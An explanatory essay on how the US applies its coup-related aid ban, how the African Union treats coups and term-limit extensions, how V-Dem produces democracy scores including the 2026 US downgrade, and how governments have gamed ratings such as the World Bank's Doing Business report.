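Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. The United States had about 1,000 troops in the country and flew surveillance drones from a base at Agadez. The State Department paused some aid in early August but did not conclude that a coup had taken place until 10 October, 76 days after Bazoum's detention. It then suspended about 200 million dollars of military and development aid under Section 7008 but continued humanitarian, food and health aid, as Responsible Statecraft's *US finally recognizes coup in Niger. Now what?* reported.

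In Niger, unlike in Egypt, the ban eventually applied. The delay mattered less than it might seem, because the State Department had already paused much of the money. The finding mainly changed who could restart the aid. While the aid was only paused, the administration could resume it whenever it liked. After 10 October it needed either a waiver or an elected government in Niger.

The State Department did much the same in Gabon, where soldiers took power on 30 August 2023. It first announced a temporary pause in aid, which The Hill's *US suspends aid to Gabon after military takeover* reported in September, and made a coup finding in October.

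### How officials have avoided a finding

The Congressional Research Service lists six other cases in which the executive branch did not invoke Section 7008.

| Case | What happened | How US officials treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras 2009 | Soldiers arrested the president and forced him into exile; the legislature and courts endorsed this | A "coup d'état" but not a "military coup" |
| Niger 2010 | Soldiers ousted a president who had extended his own rule | Suggested that he was no longer "duly elected" |
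| Burkina Faso 2014 | Commanders pressed the president to step down amid protests | A "popular uprising" |
| Zimbabwe 2017 | The army seized key sites and pressed the president to resign | Did not call it a coup; had already questioned his 2013 re-election |
| Algeria 2019 | The army chief called for the president's impeachment, and he resigned | No public comment on whether it was a coup |
| Chad 2021 | A military council took over after the president died in battle | Did not call it a coup |

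Some of these cases are hard to judge, such as Burkina Faso, where there really were large protests. Congress responded to the Honduran distinction by changing the clause's title from "military coups" to "coups d'état". But it has never defined "duly elected", and the State Department has not applied the phrase consistently. In Gabon, soldiers removed President Ali Bongo just after he claimed victory in a dubious election, and the State Department applied the ban anyway.

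US officials suspended aid to Honduras, and to Niger in 2010, as if the ban applied, but did not formally find that a coup had occurred. This left them free to restart programmes when they chose. Declining to make a finding therefore does not always mean that aid continues.

The Secretary of State also judges whether the ban should end. A coup leader can get the aid back by holding an election that he is sure to win. Over the past decade the ban has ended for two countries, Thailand after its 2019 elections and Gabon after its 2025 elections, and in both the general who had led the coup stayed in power. Prayut Chan-o-cha became prime minister of Thailand with the votes of a senate that his junta had picked, and Brice Oligui Nguema won Gabon's presidency with about 95 percent of the vote.

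### The coups of late 2025

Congress said it added the waiver to make the use of Section 7008 more consistent and transparent. An administration can now admit there was a coup and still keep the programmes it cares about, so it has less reason to avoid making a finding. The State Department made findings on Niger and Gabon in the waiver's first year, but it does not seem to have published a finding on either of two coups in late 2025.

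In Madagascar, Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced on 14 October that his army unit had taken power, immediately after the National Assembly impeached President Andry Rajoelina, according to International IDEA's *Madagascar* (2025). News Central's *US Urges Madagascar to Uphold Constitutional Order* quotes the State Department urging all parties to find a solution "in-line with the constitutional order". VOV World reported that the department also warned it might suspend aid if it concluded that this was a military coup, and that the previous year's aid was about 32 million dollars.

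The impeachment makes it arguable whether soldiers or lawmakers removed Rajoelina. But the US response was much quicker in 2009, when Rajoelina himself came to power with army backing. The State Department had suspended non-humanitarian aid by 26 March, nine days after that takeover, its spokesman confirmed (Wood 2009, *Policy Statement*). In 2026, by contrast, the US embassy announced more than 100 million dollars for Madagascar. The figure comes from a letter by Rep. Tiffany's office requesting a freeze because Madagascar had refused to let the Taiwanese president's plane cross its airspace. If the money is for health, Section 7008 might not have stopped it.

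Officers in Guinea-Bissau seized power on 26 November 2025, a day before the results of a presidential election were due. The new leader, General Horta N'Tam, was a close associate of Umaro Sissoco Embaló, the president he replaced, according to AFP's *G.Bissau junta leader promoted to highest army rank* (2026). The European Parliament's *Resolution on the grave political situation in Guinea-Bissau after the coup* (2025) noted serious allegations that the coup was staged. If the allegations are true, Embaló used soldiers to stop the count because he feared losing, and it isn't clear that anyone "deposed" him in the sense of Section 7008. The junta has scheduled new elections for 6 December 2026.

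### Presidents who extend their own rule

Section 7008 does not apply to a president who uses a referendum or a friendly court to stay in office, because nobody has deposed him. It can also protect him, since the ban applies to soldiers who remove him. The State Department avoided this result in Niger in 2010 by questioning whether the president was still "duly elected", but only after the army had acted.

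The African Union (AU), to which almost every African state belongs, has a broader rule. Its African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, adopted in 2007, lists five kinds of unconstitutional change of government that can lead to suspension from the AU. They include coups and constitutional changes that infringe the principles of democratic change of government. The AU's practice therefore shows whether a broader rule would be enough to reach these presidents.

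Guinea is a good test because the same president first extended his own rule and was then overthrown. In March 2020 Alpha Condé pushed through a new constitution that allowed him a third term, which he won that October after deadly unrest. The AU did not suspend Guinea. When soldiers overthrew Condé on 5 September 2021, the AU suspended the country within a week. Likewise, Section 7008 has applied to Guinea only since the coup.

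The AU has acted quickly against most coups. It suspended Egypt two days after the army removed Morsi, while Washington never reached a finding. It suspended Madagascar in October 2025, as the American Foreign Policy Council noted, and after the coup in Guinea-Bissau the chair of its commission repeated the policy of "zero tolerance", according to JURIST's *UN Secretary-General condemns Guinea-Bissau coup following national elections*. But it has never suspended a country because a sitting president changed the constitution to stay in power, although more than a dozen African presidents have loosened or removed their term limits since 2000. The nearest case is Côte d'Ivoire in 2010, where Laurent Gbagbo refused to leave after losing an election. Eki Omorogbe, a legal scholar, called her 2011 article on the AU's response to coups *A Club of Incumbents?*

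Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because a coup happens on a known date and nobody doubts who is in charge afterwards, while a constitutional amendment may have real public support. But an impartial assessor would presumably have found at least one bad case among so many. A council of fifteen member governments decides on AU suspensions. Any of their presidents might fear a coup, and some have changed their own constitutions.

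Governments can act against a fellow leader in time, though they rarely do. In October 2009 ECOWAS, West Africa's regional bloc, suspended Niger after President Mamadou Tandja had dissolved parliament and the constitutional court to extend his rule. Soldiers removed him four months later.

The Congressional Research Service has asked whether independent third parties should help decide when Section 7008 applies, and whether the ban should cover leaders who bypass term limits. The AU's record suggests that both changes would be needed. If an AU suspension had triggered the ban, it would have applied to Egypt within two days of the coup. It still would not have covered Condé's third term or Chad, which the AU declined to suspend in 2021.

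### Did discretion preserve leverage?

Diplomats have a serious argument for choosing when to declare a coup. *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) argues that declaring one too early can help a shaky attempt succeed, while declaring it late, or never, can look like acceptance. It recommends isolating the plotters while the coup might still fail, then negotiating with them once they are secure. An automatic ban does not allow for that change of approach. The United States also wants bases, overflight rights and intelligence from some governments that took power in coups.

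In these cases, though, waiting never returned a deposed leader to office. Bazoum did not return during the 76 days, and Morsi died in custody in 2019. If the aim was to keep a partner, Egypt is a success, since military cooperation survived. In Niger, the junta ended the military agreement in March 2024, and US forces left that year. Elimian (2026) reported in *Debatable* that J. Peter Pham, a former Trump administration envoy, blames the loss of the two bases there on what he calls Biden-era "virtue signaling". The junta might equally have wanted the Americans out whatever US officials said.

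The State Department applied the ban to Thailand for five years and the alliance continued, which is some evidence that a coup finding need not ruin a relationship. But the junta stayed in power throughout, so the ban doesn't seem to have sped up its exit much.

It is harder to tell whether Section 7008 deters coups. Africa has had ten successful coups in the 2020s, but nobody knows how many it would have had without the threat of losing aid. An officer who has seen the US government avoid the word "coup" can reasonably take that threat less seriously.

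The Council on Foreign Relations also concludes that US leverage is strongest when early signs of democratic erosion appear, before Section 7008 applies. Alexander Noyes of the Brookings Institution made a similar point to Elimian about Zimbabwe, whose president, he said, was trying to stay in office past his term limit. Noyes thinks punishing such moves would prevent some coups, because coups often follow them.

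In 2026 the Trump administration was rebuilding ties with the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Nick Checker, who runs the State Department's Africa bureau, told Elimian that lecturing them about democratic norms was ineffective. According to allAfrica, the administration reportedly decided in February to end all humanitarian funding to those three countries and four others, citing a weak link to US national interests. Section 7008 would not have cut that aid. Donors that cut aid for unrelated reasons weaken the threat of a coup ban, because a government that expects to lose the money anyway has less to fear from the ban.

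## How V-Dem produces a democracy score, and the 2026 downgrade of the United States

The State Department judges whether a coup has happened and must then stop the aid itself, so it has a reason not to examine the facts too closely. V-Dem has no aid or military bases at stake. It also scores every country every year, so it can detect a slow takeover that no coup law covers. Whether it would make a good trigger depends on how reliable its scores are, a question that became much more pressing when V-Dem published its score for the United States in March 2026.

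### From expert to rating

According to Our World in Data's *The ‘Varieties of Democracy’ data*, V-Dem's own team records plain facts, such as whether a legislature has two chambers. Outside experts answer the questions that need judgement. A country typically has about 25 experts, about five for each topic, though small countries have fewer. For example, a researcher who works on German elections and parties fills in the surveys on those topics for Germany.

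V-Dem's regional managers look for experts, usually academics or professionals with proven knowledge of a field, according to V-Dem's *Organization Management v16*. Nord and colleagues report that 77 percent of the experts hold a PhD, 70 percent are men, and 61 percent were born in or live in the main country they rate. The last figure is a partial answer to the complaint that foreigners are doing the judging, but it would include a Hungarian who rates Hungary and moved to Vienna twenty years ago.

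Every question has a fixed set of answers. For example, experts rate how likely the legislature would be to investigate the executive for illegal or unethical conduct and report against it, from 0 (extremely unlikely) through 2 (as likely as not) to 4 (certain or nearly certain). A large fall in a score usually means that several experts, working separately, marked the country down.

### Strict and lenient raters

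One expert may give a country a 2 where another would give it a 3, so a simple average of the answers would depend partly on who happened to rate the country. *The Measurement Model and Reliability*, a chapter in V-Dem's 2020 book, describes how the project models this disagreement statistically instead.

The model assumes that each country has a true level on each question in each year, which nobody can observe directly. If z is that level, expert r perceives

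perception = z + e

where e is a random error, usually small for a reliable expert and large for an unreliable one. The expert then turns the perception into an answer using personal cut-offs. A strict expert has to see more before giving a 3. The model estimates the true levels, the cut-offs and the reliability of each expert together, from all the ratings at once.

V-Dem can adjust for differences in strictness only if experts have rated some of the same cases. Experts on the same country all rate that country, which helps to identify the strict ones. To make scores comparable between countries, V-Dem also has some experts rate other countries, and it has experts rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. If Brazil's experts rate an imaginary country lower than Denmark's experts do, Brazil's experts are probably stricter.

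Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Five experts have rated the same country, and the shared cases have revealed their habits.

| Expert | Rating (0 to 4) | Habit on shared cases | Adjusted rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | In line with the others | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | One point too generous | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | One point too strict | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3 | In line with the others | 3 | 1 |
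| E | 4 | Erratic | 4 | 0.25 |

The plain average of the ratings is 2.6, and the weighted average of the adjusted ratings is 10 ÷ 4.25, or about 2.35. V-Dem's model has a similar effect, though it doesn't subtract points this way.

The model also produces a range around each score, which is wider when the experts disagree more. V-Dem often quotes a 68 percent interval. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 68 percent chance that the true level lies inside it. The interval allows for random disagreement but not for a mistake that all the experts share. If all the experts became slightly harsher over the same few years, scores would fall everywhere and the intervals would be no wider than before.

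Experts also drop out. V-Dem's *Cautionary Notes*, written for an earlier version of the data, warn that some questions in some countries have fewer than the intended five raters. This has sometimes changed scores significantly, most likely because of which experts left rather than any change in the country. V-Dem advises against relying on estimates with too few raters. The problem is probably worst for small countries, which may have the least capacity to contest a score.

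### From ratings to two indices

The Electoral Democracy Index has five parts: free expression, freedom of association, clean elections, suffrage, and whether elected officials hold office. V-Dem (2026) builds it from an additive half and a multiplicative half:

Electoral Democracy Index = ½ × (weighted average of the five parts) + ½ × (product of the five parts)

In the weighted average, freedom of expression, freedom of association and clean elections count for a quarter each, and suffrage and elected officials for an eighth each. Multiplying the parts lowers a country's score sharply if it does very badly on any one of them. A hypothetical country with perfect marks on everything but a zero for clean elections would have an average of 0.75 and a product of zero, so its index, the mean of the two, would be 0.375.

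The Liberal Democracy Index adds a liberal component, L, which is the average of three further scores: the legislature's constraints on the executive, the courts' constraints on it, and civil liberties with equality before the law. With E standing for the Electoral Democracy Index raised to the power 1.585,

Liberal Democracy Index = ¼E + ¼L + ½(E × L)

The exponent lowers middling scores, so an Electoral Democracy Index of 0.5 counts as 0.33. For the United States in 2025, the electoral index is 0.74 and L is 0.75. That makes E about 0.62, and the formula gives roughly 0.575, which matches the published 0.57 within rounding.

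Another scheme, Regimes of the World, sorts countries into four types. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free and fair, or the country's electoral index is 0.5 or lower. An electoral democracy holds free and fair multiparty elections and has an electoral index above 0.5. A liberal democracy must also have a liberal component above 0.8 and score well on access to justice and predictable law enforcement.

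Under these cut-offs, Italy counts as a liberal democracy in 2025 and Canada as an electoral one, even though Canada scored higher on the Liberal Democracy Index (0.74 against 0.64). Canada presumably narrowly misses the cut-off on one of the individual questions. Nord and colleagues mark both countries as borderline. A trigger based on a change of type would rely on a classification that V-Dem's Steering Committee has not endorsed, although it does endorse the main indices.

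### The United States in the March 2026 release

V-Dem announced in March that the US score on its Liberal Democracy Index fell 24 percent, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and that the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179. The US score on the Electoral Democracy Index fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and V-Dem reclassified the country from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy.

The drop is the largest for the United States in V-Dem's data, which go back to 1789. In its release statement, V-Dem counts only 36 larger one-year drops among 25,464 yearly country scores, the largest of them in the Netherlands in 1940. Nord and colleagues find only six larger drops since 2000. Military coups caused five of them, including two in Thailand, and the sixth was in Tunisia, where the president had seized power himself.

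The fall comes mostly from checks on the president and from free expression. The score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Free expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. One of the steepest falls on a single question was for "executive oversight", from 3.2 out of 4 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. The score for whether the legislature would investigate fell from 3.7 to 2.3.

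Nord and colleagues treat both questions as measures of congressional oversight and conclude that Congress is now unlikely to investigate presidential wrongdoing. But according to the release statement, the first question covers bodies other than the legislature, such as prosecutors or auditors. A fall in that score fits the dismissal of inspectors general at 17 or more agencies at least as well as it fits anything Congress did. The experts' answers are still bad for American democracy, but the score of 2.3 on the second question is closest to "as likely as not", which is milder than the paper's conclusion.

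The Steering Committee's statement is more careful, giving a 68 percent interval of 0.51 to 0.62 for the Liberal Democracy Index and 0.69 to 0.79 for the Electoral Democracy Index. Even 0.62 is well below the 2024 Liberal Democracy Index score of 0.75, though that score has its own margin of error, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The statement compares the new level with US scores in the 1960s and 70s. Nord and colleagues compare it with 1965, the year of the Voting Rights Act, and explain at some length that the country has not returned to the problems of that era.

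V-Dem also scores its election questions only in election years. The 2025 marks for problems such as fraud and intimidation therefore describe the November 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair. They list several federal moves in 2025 that worry them, including Justice Department lawsuits against 24 states that refused to hand over voting records, but none of these could affect the election marks. According to the statement, this limits how far the electoral index could fall in 2025. The 2026 scores, which V-Dem should publish in spring 2027, will be the first to include the midterm elections. A government could therefore spend its first year taking over election offices and keep its old election marks until it has held a vote.

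### Other indices for the same year

Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* compares V-Dem with Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company that rates countries on elections, governance, civil liberties, participation and political culture.

| US rating | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 | Electoral democracy, newly in 2025 |
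| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 90 | 84 | 81 | Free throughout |
| EIU (0 to 10) | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 | Flawed democracy since 2016 |

On a common scale of 0 to 100, the US score fell in 2025 by 18 points for V-Dem, 3 for Freedom House and 2 for the EIU. Their categories differ even more. The EIU took the US out of its top group nine years before V-Dem did, and Freedom House never has. The Polity Project, run by the Center for Systemic Peace, cut the US from its maximum of +10 in 2015 to +5 in 2020, which is below its threshold for a democracy.

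Part of the gap arises because the indexes define democracy differently. The EIU scores political participation and culture, which a president can hardly change in a year. V-Dem gives much more weight to whether other institutions restrain the executive, and it multiplies its scores together, so losses in several areas compound. Someone who worries mainly about a leader escaping the control of the legislature and courts would want an index that reacts to that, but this doesn't mean 18 points is the right amount.

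Agreement between indices is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share data and people. The World Bank's governance indicators, which the Millennium Challenge Corporation uses, include V-Dem scores among many other sources. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook* (2026) credits Svend-Erik Skaaning, a V-Dem project manager, with work on its methodology. Several of V-Dem's principal investigators sat on the International IDEA project's advisory board in its early years. If V-Dem's experts shared a blind spot, some of the other measures would probably have it too.

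### Have countries changed, or have the experts?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng asked whether the reported worldwide decline of democracy appears in facts that need little judgement to record, such as how often incumbents lose elections, their share of the vote, whether leaders evade term limits, and attacks on journalists. These indicators showed little global decline over the previous decade, while expert ratings showed a clear one. Little and Meng suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because academics and newspapers were discussing backsliding so much. They did not claim to have proved this, and accepted that democracy could be eroding in ways that only judgement can detect.

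Carl Henrik Knutsen, Kyle Marquardt, Brigitte Seim and colleagues replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that choosing and coding "objective" indicators also takes judgement, and that such indicators cover only part of what democracy means. They also reported little evidence in V-Dem's data that its experts had become harsher. Many of them work on V-Dem, which gave them both an interest in the outcome and the data needed to check.

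Hungary illustrates why neither side can easily win. V-Dem's 2025 data class it as an electoral autocracy, with an electoral index of 0.42. Four months later, Viktor Orbán lost an election and left office. Measured by whether incumbents lose, Hungary now looks like a healthy democracy. On V-Dem's account, the opposition won a contest that was tilted against it. Both can be true, since a leader may stack the media and the electoral rules and still lose if enough voters want a change. If the new autocrats mostly work through ordinary-looking laws, as Scheppele argues, counts of defeats and jailed journalists will miss much of what they do. But a claim that only experts can see the damage is very hard for an outsider to refute.

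A slow worldwide drift in experts' standards is not a good explanation for the US downgrade, because it should have lowered most countries' scores a little. From 2024 to 2025 the average Liberal Democracy Index moved only from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change. A sceptic would need to argue that the experts on the United States in particular overreacted to Donald Trump.

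Raters' political views may have influenced the downgrade. Pew's surveys show that ordinary Americans' views of their democracy depend strongly on who governs. Between April 2024 and March 2026, the share of Republicans who called US democracy a good example for other countries rose from 17 to 38 percent, while the share of Democrats fell from 22 to 12 percent. American academics lean well to the left, and V-Dem's raters are mostly academics. V-Dem keeps their identities confidential, which makes it harder for a government to punish them but also prevents outsiders from checking how they vote.

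The closest test for the kind of bias that Little and Meng had in mind is *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues. It uses 19 surveys from Bright Line Watch, a project that has surveyed US political scientists and the public about American democracy since 2017. Experts who had rated for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than other experts, and neither were those who answered the surveys most often or those who were vocal about American democracy on Twitter. This counts against the idea that V-Dem attracts alarmists or that frequent exposure to the online argument makes experts gloomier. But the study compares experts with each other, so it would not reveal a bias common to the whole profession, and Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues say they could not test the hypothesis directly. The study also predates Trump's second term.

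The timing of news could also affect the ratings. V-Dem's scores describe a country on 31 December and come out the following March, so experts are probably judging the year while its last events are fresh, and may give those events more weight than events in the spring. V-Dem's *Methodology v16* refers readers to an analysis by Tetteh and Edgell (2024) of how plausible it is that experts' errors change over time, so the project at least treats this as an open question. Anchoring vignettes could help detect such changes, because the imaginary countries they describe stay the same from year to year. If experts rate the same description lower in 2026 than they did in 2016, their standards have changed.

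Part of the US case rests on facts anyone can count. Nord and colleagues cite the dismissal of inspectors general and the 225 executive orders issued in 2025, compared with 49 laws from Congress. These facts are not enough to establish a score of 0.57, since a president with a friendly Congress may issue many orders without breaking any rule, but they make it unlikely that the experts imagined the whole change.

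### Scores that change afterwards

V-Dem recalculates its data for every country and year at each release. New experts can also rate earlier years, and new ratings change the model's estimates of how strictly each expert rates. Nord and colleagues describe the resulting differences from earlier reports as corrections and "not a bug". Recalculating is clearly right for research, because a better estimate for 2019 is still worth having in 2026.

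Revisions to past scores cause problems for a rule that depends on them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder withholds money below 0.50, and V-Dem publishes a country's score as 0.51 but revises it to 0.49 a year later. The funder must either let the payment stand, though the country failed the test, or reclaim the money for conduct it had already accepted. A fall from one year to the next is safer to calculate within a single release, because part of an apparent fall between two releases may be due to revision.

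The list of countries that V-Dem classes as "autocratizing", or becoming less democratic, is even less stable. Nord and colleagues add a country to the list when small annual falls in its electoral index add up to more than 0.1, and then date the decline back to when the falls began. The count for a past year can therefore rise later, as it did for 2021. Ten of the 44 countries on the 2025 list are new. Eleven that the previous report counted as ongoing cases have dropped off because the method now treats their declines as finished. Some declines end in a stable autocracy, as Russia's did.

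### Money and critics

V-Dem depends on research grants. Its academic papers have listed funding from the Swedish foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, the University of Gothenburg and the European Research Council, which distributes EU money. The Swedish Research Council funds Demscore, a shared data service that includes V-Dem's data. Having several funders makes it hard for any one of them to dictate a score. But most of the money is European, and a government that loses money or compute because of a V-Dem score will certainly point that out. If the EU withheld money from a member state because of these scores, it would be relying on a project it had helped fund.

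The more immediate danger may be a loss of funding. Political scientists used Polity as a standard source for decades, but according to Pew Research Center, it has lacked consistent funding in recent years and no longer publishes annual updates. An agreement that relied on it would now have no trigger. V-Dem's institute in Gothenburg has a staff of eight, supported by project managers, regional managers and thousands of experts elsewhere, so it too would be vulnerable if a few large grants ended.

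Some governments have attacked V-Dem publicly, and it also has critics inside the project. Four of its five principal investigators, Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Knutsen and Jan Teorell, wrote a critical commentary printed at the back of the 2026 *Democracy Report*. They stand by the data and much of the analysis, and they call the US fall the "big story" of the year. But they object that the report weights countries by population, which lets India and the United States drive the global trend. They also criticize its lack of attention to uncertainty and its "inflated language", and call the lines between the four regime types arbitrary.

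Nord and colleagues lead with a population-weighted finding that democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level. They find it is back to its 1995 level when each country counts equally. Staffan Lindberg, the fifth principal investigator, directed the institute until 2025 and edited the report.

An assessor that publishes its colleagues' objections is probably more trustworthy than one that hides them. But a government contesting its score could quote V-Dem's own founders on the arbitrary categories and the language, and omit that they vouch for the data.

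## How governments game ratings and indicators

A government can raise its rating without governing better by pressuring the people who produce it, giving them false figures, or meeting each requirement they check while defeating its purpose. It can also try to persuade others to ignore the rating. V-Dem has mostly faced this last tactic so far, but governments have tried the others on other assessors, and some of those cases are well documented.

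### The rater

Between 2003 and 2019 the World Bank published a yearly report, *Doing Business*, which eventually ranked 190 economies on how easy their rules made it to start and run a firm. Governments cared about it a great deal. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said he wanted his country in the top ten by 2010 (Congressional Research Service, *The World Bank's Doing Business Report*, 2021). The rankings' data could also affect funding, because the MCC used some of the data in its scorecard.

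In January 2021 the World Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out why two editions of its *Doing Business* report contained irregular data. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) drew on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

China had ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that this did not reflect their reforms. Kim encouraged them to reform further, which he said was his answer to every country that complained. The draft of the next edition ranked China 85th. Its score had risen, but the scores of similar countries had risen more. On 16 October 2017 the team approved this draft for printing.

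At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital and needed China's cooperation. The next day, two of Kim's aides met the people in charge of the report and told them to work out how China would rank if the Bank counted Hong Kong, then 5th, as part of China. The answer was 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, rejected that idea for political reasons and asked for a calculation using only the better of the two Chinese cities in the data, which would have raised other countries as well.

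The team then looked for individual answers open to a "reasonable question" and changed three. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had the same law, so the team could give China more credit without changing any other country's score. The three changes added almost a point and returned China to 78th, its rank the year before.

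AP's *Inquiry puts ex-World Bank officials under scrutiny on China* (2021) reported that Georgieva disagreed with the findings. The board of the International Monetary Fund, which she was running by then, kept her in office. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his wish to know China's ranking for an instruction to improve it. Machen and colleagues say they do not mean to imply improper conduct by Chinese or other officials. On their account, the officials complained and the Bank's managers got the ranking improved. An assessor that badly needs a government may raise that government's score without being asked to.

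The changes to the 2020 edition of *Doing Business* had other motives. Saudi Arabia was paying the World Bank for advice, some of it on the rules that the report measured. The draft list of countries that had improved most put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report and by then a director at the Bank, told the team to get Jordan out of first place. When Jordan's data proved correct, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov also ordered the team to leave out three reforms in Azerbaijan because he suspected its government had influenced the local contributors who supplied the data. The team had confirmed most of the country's reforms.

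| Country and edition | Change to the data | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Better marks on starting a business, credit and taxes | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Better mark on the treatment of debts; less time to comply with a new sales tax | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | Less time to comply with a similar sales tax | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan, 2020 | Three reforms left out; a stricter method brought forward | 34 | 28 |

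The change moved Saudi Arabia only one place in the main ranking, but it put the country at the top of the improvers' list, which was what the people involved cared about. Azerbaijan's case shows that an assessor can also distort a rating against a government it distrusts. Djankov overruled the people who had checked, though his suspicion may have been reasonable.

The Bank announced the irregularities in August 2020, almost three years after the China edition came out. It reviewed five years of data changes, ordered an internal audit (World Bank, 2020), and published the corrected ranks that December. In September 2021 it discontinued the report, citing trust in its research (World Bank, 2021). Countries that had reformed honestly to improve their rankings also lost those rankings.

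### The data

The Bank's staff had to alter their own data to help China. A government that supplies the data itself can skip that step.

In 2000 GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, offered governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, as counted in the governments' own records. *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) compared records like these across African countries with surveys that asked families directly, and found that the payments pushed reported vaccination rates above the rates in the surveys.

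Stephen Lim and colleagues had already estimated the cost in *The Lancet* in 2008. According to official figures, countries in the scheme had vaccinated 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys supported only 7.4 million. At 20 dollars a child, the difference comes to 130 million dollars.

GAVI had foreseen some of this and required an audit. The auditors compared the totals that districts reported with the registers in the clinics. This method catches officials who inflate the clinics' figures, but not nurses who record children they never saw.

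Governments can also report false figures without knowing it. Several African countries abolished primary school fees and gave schools a grant for each pupil instead, which gave head teachers a reason to report pupils who did not exist. Sandefur and Glassman found that official enrolment figures and surveys differed by 2.4 percentage points before the change, and that the gap then grew by roughly 10 points. An outside funder could have questioned the ministry, found it honest and still paid out on the basis of false figures.

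Some governments can gain by looking poorer than they are. The World Bank and other donors give cheaper loans and more grants to the poorest countries, which they identify by national income per person. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, point out that governments that depend on aid may therefore prefer a low figure, and test whether they underreport. Underreporting is hard to establish for any one country, since a country just below the cut-off may simply be poor. The MCC's income ceiling creates the same incentive.

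In the 2022 paper *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez compared countries' reported growth with their brightness at night in satellite data. The same increase in light corresponded to more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 4 percent would be reported as 5.4 percent. The gap was larger where a government had more reason to exaggerate. If he is right, funders should put the least trust in statistics from the governments most likely to fail a test of democracy.

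### The checklist

A government can game an assessment without falsifying anything if the assessor looks at its laws one at a time and so misses the harm that ordinary rules do in combination. In *The rule of law and the Frankenstate: Why governance checklists do not work* (2013), Scheppele calls such a combination a "Frankenstate", after Frankenstein's monster.

Scheppele's best example in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* is the electoral law Hungary used in its 2014 election. She says Orbán's government borrowed from several respectable countries at once.

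- German law allows a constituency to differ from the average size by up to 25 percent, although the Venice Commission recommends no more than 10. This does little damage in Germany, because half the members of parliament come from party lists and the formula for those seats restores proportionality. Hungary halved its parliament, redrew every constituency and ended up with the same 25 percent.
- Britain gives each constituency to the candidate with the most votes, even without a majority. The Nation's *Hungary and the End of Politics* describes how Orbán combined this with the German districts.
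- Italy supplied the idea of "winner compensation". Many mixed electoral systems add the votes of losing candidates to their parties' national lists, so that those votes still count for something. Hungary also adds the winner's surplus. If a candidate wins by 20,000 votes to 15,000, the loser's list gets 15,000 votes and the winner's list gets 4,999.

Orbán's party, Fidesz, also wrote the boundaries of each constituency into a law that only a two-thirds vote could change. According to Scheppele's slides for the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2018), the Election Commission had no part in drawing them, and it is still unknown who did.

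Fidesz's vote fell from more than 2.7 million in 2010 to fewer than 2.3 million in 2014, Scheppele wrote on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law. The party still won two-thirds of the seats in 2014, with about 45 percent of the list vote.

Hungary's new constitution passed outside review in much the same way. The Venice Commission criticised the haste and secrecy with which Fidesz wrote it but asked for few changes to its content. The constitution ended the right of anyone to challenge a law before the Constitutional Court. The Commission regretted this but could not object on principle, because no European standard required such a right. A government lawyer could answer almost any criticism by naming a democracy with the same rule.

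Outsiders are more likely to object when a government breaks a rule they already agree on. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez abolished the senate and ended public funding of political parties without much complaint from constitutional experts, since many democracies have neither. They objected loudly when he tried to remove presidential term limits. Both he and Rafael Correa in Ecuador left term limits to later amendments, and Scheppele wonders whether they waited to avoid drawing attention to their new constitutions.

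The Frankenstate argument is hard to apply because every constitution combines borrowed parts. An assessor who may condemn a combination can condemn almost any government, and the target can fairly ask what the standard is. Election results don't easily settle the question. In 2024 Britain's Labour Party won 63 percent of the seats with 34 percent of the vote, a wider gap than Hungary's in 2014. Hungary's rules also rewarded whoever came first, and in April 2026 they gave Péter Magyar a two-thirds majority, although Orbán had designed the system for himself. Scheppele is still right that a checklist would miss a Frankenstate, because each borrowed rule would pass. But identifying one requires a judgement about who is likely to win the next few elections, and people will disagree about that.

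### The rater's reputation

A government that cannot change its rating can try to weaken the rating's influence. In March 2021 Freedom House lowered India's rating from Free to Partly Free, and at about the same time V-Dem reclassified the country as an electoral autocracy. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, responded that such groups "invent their rules, their parameters", openDemocracy reported.

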